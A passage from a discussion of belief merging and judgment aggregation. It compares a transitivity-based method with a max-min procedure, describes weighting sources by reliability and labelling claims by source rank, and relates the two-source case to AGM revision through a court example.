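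The drawback is that conflict spreads easily. If one source ranks three states x, y, z and another ranks them z, x, y, both place x above y. But the first source puts y above z and the second puts z above x, so the group also places y above x, and its unanimous opinion becomes a conflict. The max-min procedure keeps x above y here, by 2 to 1, because it counts supporters.

The method works better when some sources are more reliable than others. A source's opinion on a pair then counts only if no higher-ranked source has a view on it. The group applies this rule before drawing inferences by transitivity, so that no inference rests on an opinion that a more reliable source has overruled. The max-min procedure lacks this safeguard, so the rejected belief in the intention could send the case to a higher court.

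Each claim in the combined result can be labelled with the rank of the highest-ranked source that supports it. Groups can then pool their results in any order, without going back to the original sources. With two sources of unequal rank, the method gives AGM revision, in which the source of the new information outranks the person receiving it. On this reading, the law in the court example is a source that outranks every judge.
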